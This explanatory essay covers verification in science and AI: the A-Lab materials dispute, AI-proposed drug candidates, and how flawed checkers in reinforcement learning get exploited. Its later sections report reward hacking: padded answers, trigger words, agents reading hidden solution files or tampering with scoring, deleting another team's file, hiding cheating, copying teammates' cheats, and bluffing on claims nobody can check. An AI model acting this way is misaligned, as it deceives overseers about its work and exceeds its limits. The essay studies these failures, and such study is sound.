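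In another of the paper's examples, four of five slot machines pay out 25% of the time and the fifth pays out 75% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine picks it on 60% of turns and each of the others on 10%. Suppose a model that imitates the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But if the model makes the same error of counting its own choice as expert evidence, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

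In two of the three 20-turn runs that Ortega and colleagues show for this method, the model settled mostly on a wrong machine. With the correction, it was mainly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These runs illustrate the mathematics, but there are too few of them to measure how often the error occurs.

A language model has the same problem because its own sentences stay in the conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. People who state what's on a menu usually know, so a model that learned from their text may treat its earlier sentence as evidence about the menu, even though it made the sentence up.

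Ortega and colleagues train a model to avoid this error by letting it act and then having an expert show what the expert would have done at that point. The expert must be available during training, because a recorded demonstration can't show what would have followed a different action. The researchers consider the error negligible when the observations already reveal what the expert knew. Reinforcement learning normally avoids the error because its standard mathematics doesn't count the agent's actions as evidence. Current chatbots get a lot of reinforcement learning, so they are probably less prone to the error than a pure text predictor would be.

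### A robot laboratory and its new materials

Intervening doesn't remove the need to interpret the result. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. A prediction $O$ follows from the hypothesis $H$ together with assumptions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ about the instruments, the materials and much else:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \cdots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

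If a predicted observation $O$ doesn't happen, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. If both groups in a drug trial recover at the same rate, the drug may be useless, or the pills may have spoiled in a warm storeroom. A successful prediction can also mislead, because a different hypothesis may predict the same $O$.

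A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, ran into this second difficulty. Its robots mix and heat powders, and software analyzes the product, determines whether the synthesis worked and adjusts the recipe if it didn't. In a paper first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) wrote that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

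The software used X-ray diffraction to check whether the intended material had been made. In this technique, a machine directs X-rays at a powder and records the angles at which they emerge strongly, which appear as peaks on a graph. The arrangement of the atoms determines the peaks, so the software can compare the measured pattern with the one expected for the intended material. But the pattern doesn't preserve all the information about the structure, and several structures can give the same pattern.

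In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 products, including two that had needed human help. The A-Lab paper had classed 36 of these as full successes, but they found at least one problem with 35 of the 36, and several problems with some.

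| Problem | Claimed successes affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how different metal atoms are arranged in a crystal. They may alternate regularly or occupy the same positions at random. Many of A-Lab's targets were regular versions of known random materials. If the magnesium and nickel atoms in one target, Mg₃NiO₄, had been in the predicted order, its X-ray diffraction pattern should have had an extra peak near 21 degrees. The peak was missing, and the pattern matched a well-studied mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide.

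An X-ray pattern can't show whether the tin and antimony atoms in Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ are ordered or random. The two elements scatter X-rays so similarly that both versions give almost identical patterns, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however precise the measurement. Only another kind of test could show that the atoms are ordered. Leeman and colleagues think the sample was most likely the known random version, which is related to the pigment Naples yellow.

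The critics' evidence has limits too. They had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't regard their own fits as definitive. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, posted additional data in December 2023 in support of the original results. He had no doubt a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

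Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published an *Author Correction*. They had reanalyzed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. It upheld the software's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and replaced the word with "inorganic" in the paper's title.

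The two sides still disagree about what many of the samples were. But the correction withdraws the claim that made the paper exciting, although no one found a broken or tampered instrument. Measuring a powder can't show that it is new unless someone also compares it with everything chemists have already made, and many known compounds, especially disordered ones, are missing from the database A-Lab relied on.

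### When an AI proposes and a laboratory tests

AI systems can now suggest far more experiments than laboratories can perform. Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents built on Gemini, reads the literature, writes hypotheses and ranks them through a tournament of debates between the agents. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

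Cancer specialists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five to test on cells in the laboratory. Three inhibited the leukemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs that had no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three of those, and one, KIRA6, worked. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three hypotheses, and experiments supported two of them.

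Six of the eleven tested ideas succeeded, but nobody knows how the 25 leukemia candidates left out of the first test would have done, and specialists' knowledge helped determine which ones were tested. The researchers also chose which problems to take to the laboratory and report. They had generated predictions for 34 types of cancer, but they describe drug tests for only one. Measuring how much Co-Scientist added would also require knowing how often drugs that specialists picked without it pass the same tests.

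Gottweis and colleagues call their laboratory results preliminary and say they don't guarantee success in patients. KIRA6 inhibited one type of leukemia cell at 10 nanomolar, a very low concentration, while the non-leukemia comparison cells needed 180, which is a promising gap. But two other types of leukemia cell needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose strong enough to inhibit them would inhibit the comparison cells even more. Binimetinib, one of the first three successes, had already shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial with heavily treated patients. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment, which the cell test can't evaluate.

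The standard for success can also change between rounds. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of drugs against breast cancer cells. Three of the first 12 pairs scored above the positive controls, which are treatments that researchers expect to work. After researchers gave GPT-4 these results, it proposed four new pairs, three of which had "positive synergy scores", meaning the drugs did more together than expected from their separate effects. That standard is easier to meet, so the apparent rise from 25% to 75% doesn't show that GPT-4 learned from the experiments.

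An AI system may interpret the data as well. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, also called Robin, that proposed 30 drugs for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Researchers tested five of its top suggestions on retinal cells, gave it the results and then tested ten more drugs. Robin's analysis found that the best of these, ripasudil, increased the cells' ability to clear debris 7.5-fold. A human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Any analyst has to decide which cells to count, and Robin's answers can vary from one run to the next. Another account of the work gives Robin's figure as 1.89, so 7.5 may have been an outlier. Both analyses found that the drug helped, but they differ greatly on how much. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports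 further tests in cells taken more directly from human eyes. These tests make the effect more believable, but they don't show that the drug saves anyone's sight.

Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist has little access to negative results, because scientists often don't publish them. If a laboratory finds that an idea fails but doesn't publish the result, the next system that reads the literature may propose the idea again.

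### How long a drug trial takes

Cells in a dish can respond within days, but learning whether a drug helps people takes much longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to choose the protein it acts on. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the company's Alex Zhavoronkov says that Insilico can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that development then moves at the usual pace.

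An earlier, smaller trial measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. According to AJMC, the average change was +98.4 milliliters (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in patients taking 60 milligrams a day and −20.3 milliliters (−116.1 to 75.6) in those taking a placebo. If the groups are independent, the difference between them is about 119 milliliters, with an interval of roughly −11 to 248. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't quite rule out that the drug has no effect. It also covers only 12 weeks, as Insilico Medicine (2026) notes in its own announcement, and the data on patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive.

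The new Phase 3 trial will randomly assign 320 patients to rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, without telling them or their doctors who gets which. Insilico dosed the first patient in September 2026, so the full results will take at least a year from then. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

Testing each of Co-Scientist's 30 leukemia candidates in a trial of this size would take 9,600 patients. Most AI-proposed drugs will therefore never reach such a trial, and researchers will have to choose among them using cell tests, animal studies and what other people have written.

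## Whether a checker stays reliable when a model is trained against it

A language model in training changes in response to its checker, unlike a leukemia drug, which stays the same after passing a cell test. After each batch of answers, RLVR adjusts the model to pass more often, whether the answers passed because they were right or because the checker made a mistake. A checker that was accurate on the model's early answers can therefore be inaccurate on later ones. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much harm it does.

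### How training reinforces a false pass

The common version of RLVR, which favors answers that score above their group's average, is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In a group of $G$ answers to one question, an answer with reward $r_i$ (usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure) has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

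The larger the advantage, the more training reinforces the answer. A negative advantage makes the answer less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of the leap-year function, and the checker is the three-test suite that leaves out the year 1900. Two versions are correct and pass. A third forgets the rule about centuries but passes too, and the other five fail. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so the advantages are

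$$\text{pass: } \frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \qquad \text{fail: } \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

Training reinforces the faulty function exactly as much as each of the correct ones.

On a harder problem, the faulty function might be the only one of the eight that passes. Its advantage would then be about +2.65, because the formula gives more weight to a rare success. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

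### Random and systematic errors

If the checker wrongly accepts one answer among the many thousands in a training run, the error does little harm unless the model can get the same mistake accepted again.

A checker's errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that fail. As Gupta and Joshi explain, a correct answer then earns more than a wrong one, on average, by

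$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a checker misjudges 20% of answers at random, correct answers pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so $J$, the difference between these rates, is 0.6. The model can't make the random errors favor it more often, so answering correctly is still the best way to pass, though the model learns this more slowly. If $J$ is zero, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favors wrong answers.

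*Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that noisy verdicts with a positive $J$ mostly slow training, and that false passes often do more damage than wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that in its experiments with code, a checker with a $J$ of 0.3 led to a score of 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 for an accurate checker.

A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, which the model may learn to produce. Suppose a checker's only error is to accept every answer that contains the word "python", and one answer in 200 contains it at first. The checker then wrongly passes at most 0.5% of answers. But an answer with that word always passes, so the model gains by including it in any answer that might otherwise fail.

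Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted an error like this in arithmetic training. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained model solved 0.6% of problems on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage, because the model gained too little from using it. The size of the drop depended on how much the trigger helped and how often the model used it before training.

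Models also exploit checker errors that nobody planted. Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles that require finding a general rule behind labeled examples, but the checker tested only whether the labels were correct. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which the checker was a language model that tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening. After training, 94% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

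### The evidence that training tolerates errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) is the best-known evidence on the other side. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They chose groups of answers at random and reversed every verdict in those groups. With an accurate checker, the model's score rose from about 49% to 89%. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the final score was within one percentage point of that result, and at 30% it was about two points below it. From 40% upward, the model did much worse.

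The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain this tolerance. Reversing a group's verdicts turns every advantage from $A$ to $-A$. If this happens to a fraction $p$ of groups, the average push is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% the push is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction.

The result at 20% noise is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors in individual answers did more harm than errors in whole groups. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of answers lowered the best score by 3.6 points, though this comes from only two runs. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 76% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

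Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots, so their main result is compatible with that of Egashira and colleagues. It is still unclear which kind of error real checkers make and whether models find it.

### Test suites with natural gaps

A weak test suite makes persistent errors, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this harms training, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python problems for 400 steps. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using a larger set, about 105 per problem. Zhang repeated the comparison five times and scored both copies with the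 larger set of tests on problems not used in training.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model trained on them finished only 0.2 points behind, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The small gap can't be explained by the false passes being correct programs, since about 48% of the 2,821 were wrong (the rest were mostly disputable or due to flaws in the larger tests). The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and it did not learn to make them more often, as false passes were equally common at the start and end of training.

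These models are very small and the runs were short. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result for small open models, which learned to exploit flawed checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Neither result is much evidence about frontier models, which can find exploits that these models can't.

### Mistakes that many problems share

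Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, November 2026) proposed an explanation for why the studies disagree. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 11 as the answer to 3 × 4 but rejects it on the other 63 problems. Training on 3 × 4 makes 11 more likely, while training on the other problems makes it less likely each time the model tries it. All the problems use the same network, so those rejections also lower the chance of 11 on 3 × 4. If the checker accepts 11 on every problem, no rejections counter the increase. Roughly, a wrong answer spreads when the checker accepts it more often than it accepts the model's answers in general.

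Before training, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the figure ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so that average alone isn't clear evidence that training made things worse. With a learning rate three times as high, however, false passes increased in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer hardly mattered.

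This explanation fits the other studies fairly well. In the largest group of errors Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn. The word "python", by contrast, works on every question. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since the network has about 100,000 parameters and does only multiplication.

Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of a checker's errors, and the models trained against the repaired checkers differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. The most helpful repairs target mistakes that the model already tends to make on many problems. Counting the checker's errors doesn't identify those mistakes.

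### Checkers that measure only part of a good answer

Checkers often measure only one part of a good answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using access rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by citing the features that led to it, such as the user's role or the website involved. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers could therefore train the model with a flawed checker and measure its true score with a perfect one.

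They weakened the checker in seven ways. One version tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Suppose three features settle it and a model cites eight, including those three. The eight are certainly sufficient, so the model gets full marks. But only 3/8 of its citations are relevant, and the true score, which combines relevance with completeness, is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 1}{0.375 + 1} \approx 0.55$$

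Before training, the researchers measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The table compares these error rates with the model's true scores after 150 training steps. Its true score before training was 0.73.

| What the checker rewarded | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and completeness (the perfect checker) | 0% | 0.84 and 0.91 in two runs |
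| Relevance and completeness, but confusing some related features | 3% | 0.84 and 0.81 in two runs |
| Completeness only | 13% | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency only | 21% | 0.67 |
| The correct decision only | 50% | 0.71 |

The model trained on sufficiency learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Its checker gave it 0.94, so anyone watching the reward would have thought training was going very well. The model trained only on the decision failed for a different reason. It almost always gave the right decision from the start, so in 137 of the 150 steps all its answers earned the same reward and it learned nothing.

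One of the remaining versions, which misread citations at random, weakened the learning, while a language model used as the checker did no harm. The loss from the sufficiency checker appeared in all ten replication runs, but its size varied and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their test before training can therefore show that a checker is likely to reward padding, but not how much damage will follow.

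### Weak and strong model graders

For medical advice or scientific explanations, developers often have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two graders, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the grader the whole panel rejected.

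| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak grader, science | 63% | 75% |

With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak grader made about seven times as many. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end.

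Using a stronger grader still didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. A panel of frontier models preferred the model trained with the strong grader when judging answers against the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when judging overall quality without it. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were longer and less accurate. The rubrics mostly rewarded mentioning things, so a gap remained between what they rewarded and overall quality even when the grader applied them well. The panel is also made up of language models, so it may share some of the graders' mistakes.

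### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record of questions, answers and verdicts isn't enough to detect false passes. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another, but the checker gives exactly the same verdicts in both. The model learns the same things and the records are identical, so no program that sees only the record can tell the two cases apart, even with more verdicts from the same checker.

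Someone has to check some of the accepted answers for correctness by another method. Moya and colleagues call this an audit, and they use its results to adjust training so that wrong accepted answers become less likely and correct ones more likely. In their test with a language model, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed that fall. The audits have to be accurate, and the adjustment has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the flawed reward.

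### How often current models cheat

These training experiments used small models. Outsiders can't see how frontier models are trained and can only test the finished models. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the solution and the tests to the files for each of 89 programming tasks, then recorded whether each agent opened or changed the files in that folder. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent did so.

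| Model | No instruction | General warning not to exploit flaws | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the middle column the most realistic, since developers can tell an agent not to cheat but don't know every flaw in advance. They also call the rates lower bounds, because the test detects only the cheating it was built to detect. However, a note in the folder described its contents without forbidding anyone to read them, so an agent given no instruction broke no explicit rule by reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

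Newer models do much better on a different test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the safety-testing company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for several models that the tracker's front page leaves out.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
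| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

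### What a low rate shows

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on the same test is far too large to be chance, so some developers have found ways to reduce this kind of cheating. Rogero concluded in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests, but the later results suggest that this isn't inevitable. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

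But how often a model cheats depends on the test. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models they studied, including Claude Opus 5, on two other evaluations. In one, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring what the user asked for. Each of the four did so at least 78% of the time. In the other, none cheated more than 2% of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the folder test and least often when the tests contradicted the instructions.

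The measured rate of cheating also depends on how carefully someone looks for it. Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, had found little cheating, and one found it in only 0.3% of logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs of 22 models on security tasks one by one. Under ordinary conditions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. Strict instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on security tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked.

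The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Even if the cheating rate stayed the same, a larger share of passes would be false on harder tasks, because fewer would be honest. If an agent cheats its way to a pass in 1% of runs, about one pass in 81 is false when it honestly completes 80% of runs, and half are false when it honestly completes only 1%.

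Most of these tests run one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put agents based on six frontier models in groups where they could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A low rate of cheating among single agents therefore doesn't reliably predict how a large team will behave.

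### Which repairs work, and how to settle the dispute

Fixes to the checker or its environment have worked best when someone knew where the flaw was. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 88%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, without reducing honest success. Meituan added extra inspection to its Lean prover's reward, which also reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Replacing a weak grader with a strong one stopped wrongly awarded credit from increasing but did not fix the flaws in the rubric. In Zhang's experiment, replacing each problem's few original tests with about a hundred others made the training reward more accurate but barely improved the model. Instructions not to cheat take almost no effort to add and usually help, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more when given a general warning.

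An experiment could test whether the kind of error a checker makes matters more than the number of errors. Researchers would train copies of the same model on the same programming problems, each with a different checker. All the checkers would have the same false-pass rate at the start. One would make random errors, and another would accept a different wrong program for each problem. The other three would each accept a single trick that works on every problem. Before training, the model would use the first trick often, the second rarely and the third never. A much stricter checker, not used in training, would record the true score throughout. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with larger models and longer training runs.

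If the true scores stayed close together, developers could mostly rely on a low error rate. If only the model that had often used the trick before training got worse, they could look for such tricks in the untrained model's answers and repair the checker before training. It would be worrying if larger models, which had never used the trick, also discovered it during training, because an inspection beforehand would miss the most damaging errors. Developers would then have to keep auditing accepted answers throughout training.

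## What training on checkable tasks does to claims nobody can check

Better checkers and careful audits help only where there is some way to check an answer. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot to add up last spring's invoices, then to explain why sales fell. A program can confirm the total but not the explanation. Nor can a program confirm the answers to many other questions people ask, such as whether an essay is persuasive or which of two job offers to take.

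Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on questions whose answers can be checked. It could make them more honest about questions nobody can check, less honest, or neither. Honesty is different from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie by comparing their statements with their beliefs, and warns that developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty. A chatbot that blames the weather for poor sales may be wrong but honest. If it invents a customer survey to support that explanation, it is being dishonest, even if the weather was the cause.

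### The hopeful case

To pass hard checks, a model has to plan, look for its own mistakes and abandon ideas that don't work. These habits would help with almost any question. The same network produces all of a model's answers, so a habit it learns in mathematics or code could appear elsewhere.

*SETA* (2026) shows such a habit forming. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on command-line tasks. At first it ran commands immediately and kept hitting the same errors. After training it reasoned before acting and adapted to the errors it met, such as a missing administrator permission. In one example, the trained model succeeded at a task that involved setting up a web server's logs. Two versions without the training failed, although one wrote 11 times as much text.

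But this habit formed on tasks where a program could check the result, such as whether a server's logs work, and there is less evidence from outside such tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that Claude Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, but this is one experienced user's impression. Companies also train their models directly for honesty and safety, so practice on mathematics and code may not be the cause of an improvement in a finished model.

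### How scoring can reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making things up partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose two models take a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and both can answer 60 correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one answers "I don't know" and finishes with 60 points, while the other guesses, gets 10 right, and finishes with 70.

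| | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Score, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise | 60 | 70 |
| Score, with 1 point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 40 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that gave 30 wrong answers ranks higher. In general, if a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and "I don't know" earns zero, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering when

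$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile at any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, only above 75%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and MATH, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change how such benchmarks are scored instead of adding separate tests for hallucination, because developers compete on the benchmarks that already dominate the rankings.

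RLVR usually scores answers in the same way, so this scoring can train a model to guess as well as rank it higher for guessing. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Song and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse mathematics problems that have no answer. Adding such problems to the training, and rewarding refusals only on those, restored the refusals. This is fairly direct evidence that training on answerable questions can damage honesty about unanswerable ones, at least within mathematics. It also suggests that the damage comes from leaving unanswerable problems out of the training and isn't inevitable.

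### When a model learns to bluff

Sometimes a checker can confirm one answer to a question but not the opposite answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small models whether a Python function was correct. If a model answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the function failed. A program tested the input, and the model earned a reward $r$ if it worked. If the model answered "correct", it earned a reward $b$ without any check, since passing tests can't show that a function is right on every input. (The researchers could have caught these particular bugs with more tests, but left the tests out to imitate bugs that real test suites miss.)

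Calling a buggy function correct was therefore a bluff that always paid $b$. Suppose a model's counterexamples work 70% of the time and $r$ is 1, so looking for a bug earns 0.7 on average. If $b$ is 0.5, looking pays better, but if $b$ is 0.8, bluffing does. With $p$ as the success rate, the researchers predicted that honesty would survive training if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

They tested this with two code models, four versions of a logic task and a set of school mathematics problems. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they defined as giving the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Runs with a ratio well below 1 usually did collapse. Since a developer can measure $p$ before training, the ratio could be used to spot a dangerous reward in advance.

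The paper's title refers to what happens when the ratio is just below 1. Bluffing earns more reward at first, so the model attempts an honest answer less often. But the checker rewards an honest attempt only if it succeeds, so the model also gets better at answering honestly. If it improves quickly enough, honesty starts to earn more than bluffing before the honest attempts disappear. In one version of the logic task with a ratio of 0.95, the rate of honest answers fell and then recovered to between 68 and 85% in all four runs.

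To test whether the checker caused the recovery, the researchers compared it with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs stayed honest or recovered. This suggests that the check itself helped preserve honesty, which supports the hopeful case to some extent.

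Rewarding the honest answer more heavily helps only up to a point, however. When the reward ratio was 3, both code models found most of the bugs but called about half of the correct functions buggy. In one run that trained only on buggy functions, a model that had recognized 80% of correct functions before training recognized none after 30 steps. The training carried over to correct functions only as a general tendency to answer "buggy". This result is a concern for overseers who want careful judgement to carry over, because a model can become more critical of everything without getting better at telling good work from bad.

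A harsh penalty for wrong answers caused a similar problem in the school mathematics test, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". The model initially answered about 70% of the problems correctly. It kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3 points, but when the penalty was about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. So the fix that Kalai and colleagues propose needs a moderate penalty, or the model may answer "I don't know" to problems it can solve.

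The bluffing models still represented the difference between the two kinds of case, even though their answers no longer reflected it. In the easier logic task, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some rules. In ten collapsed models, a probe that the researchers had fitted before training still scored conclusions that followed above those that didn't 92 to 99% of the time. But the scores had also shifted toward the bluff, so the probe's original cutoff now misclassified most of the false conclusions.

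Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward for checked answers, then lowering it once the model has improved. On the harder logic task, models trained this way ended up honest 78 to 82% of the time, compared with 20 to 47% for models given the lower reward from the start.

These models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for no more than 200 steps, and many of the results come from only one run each. They show how a reward can make an uncheckable claim less reliable when other parts of the work are checked. But the bluffs concerned the same kind of task that the model was practicing, so the results don't show how the same training affects an unrelated claim, such as an explanation of falling sales.

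### Learning what the grader wants

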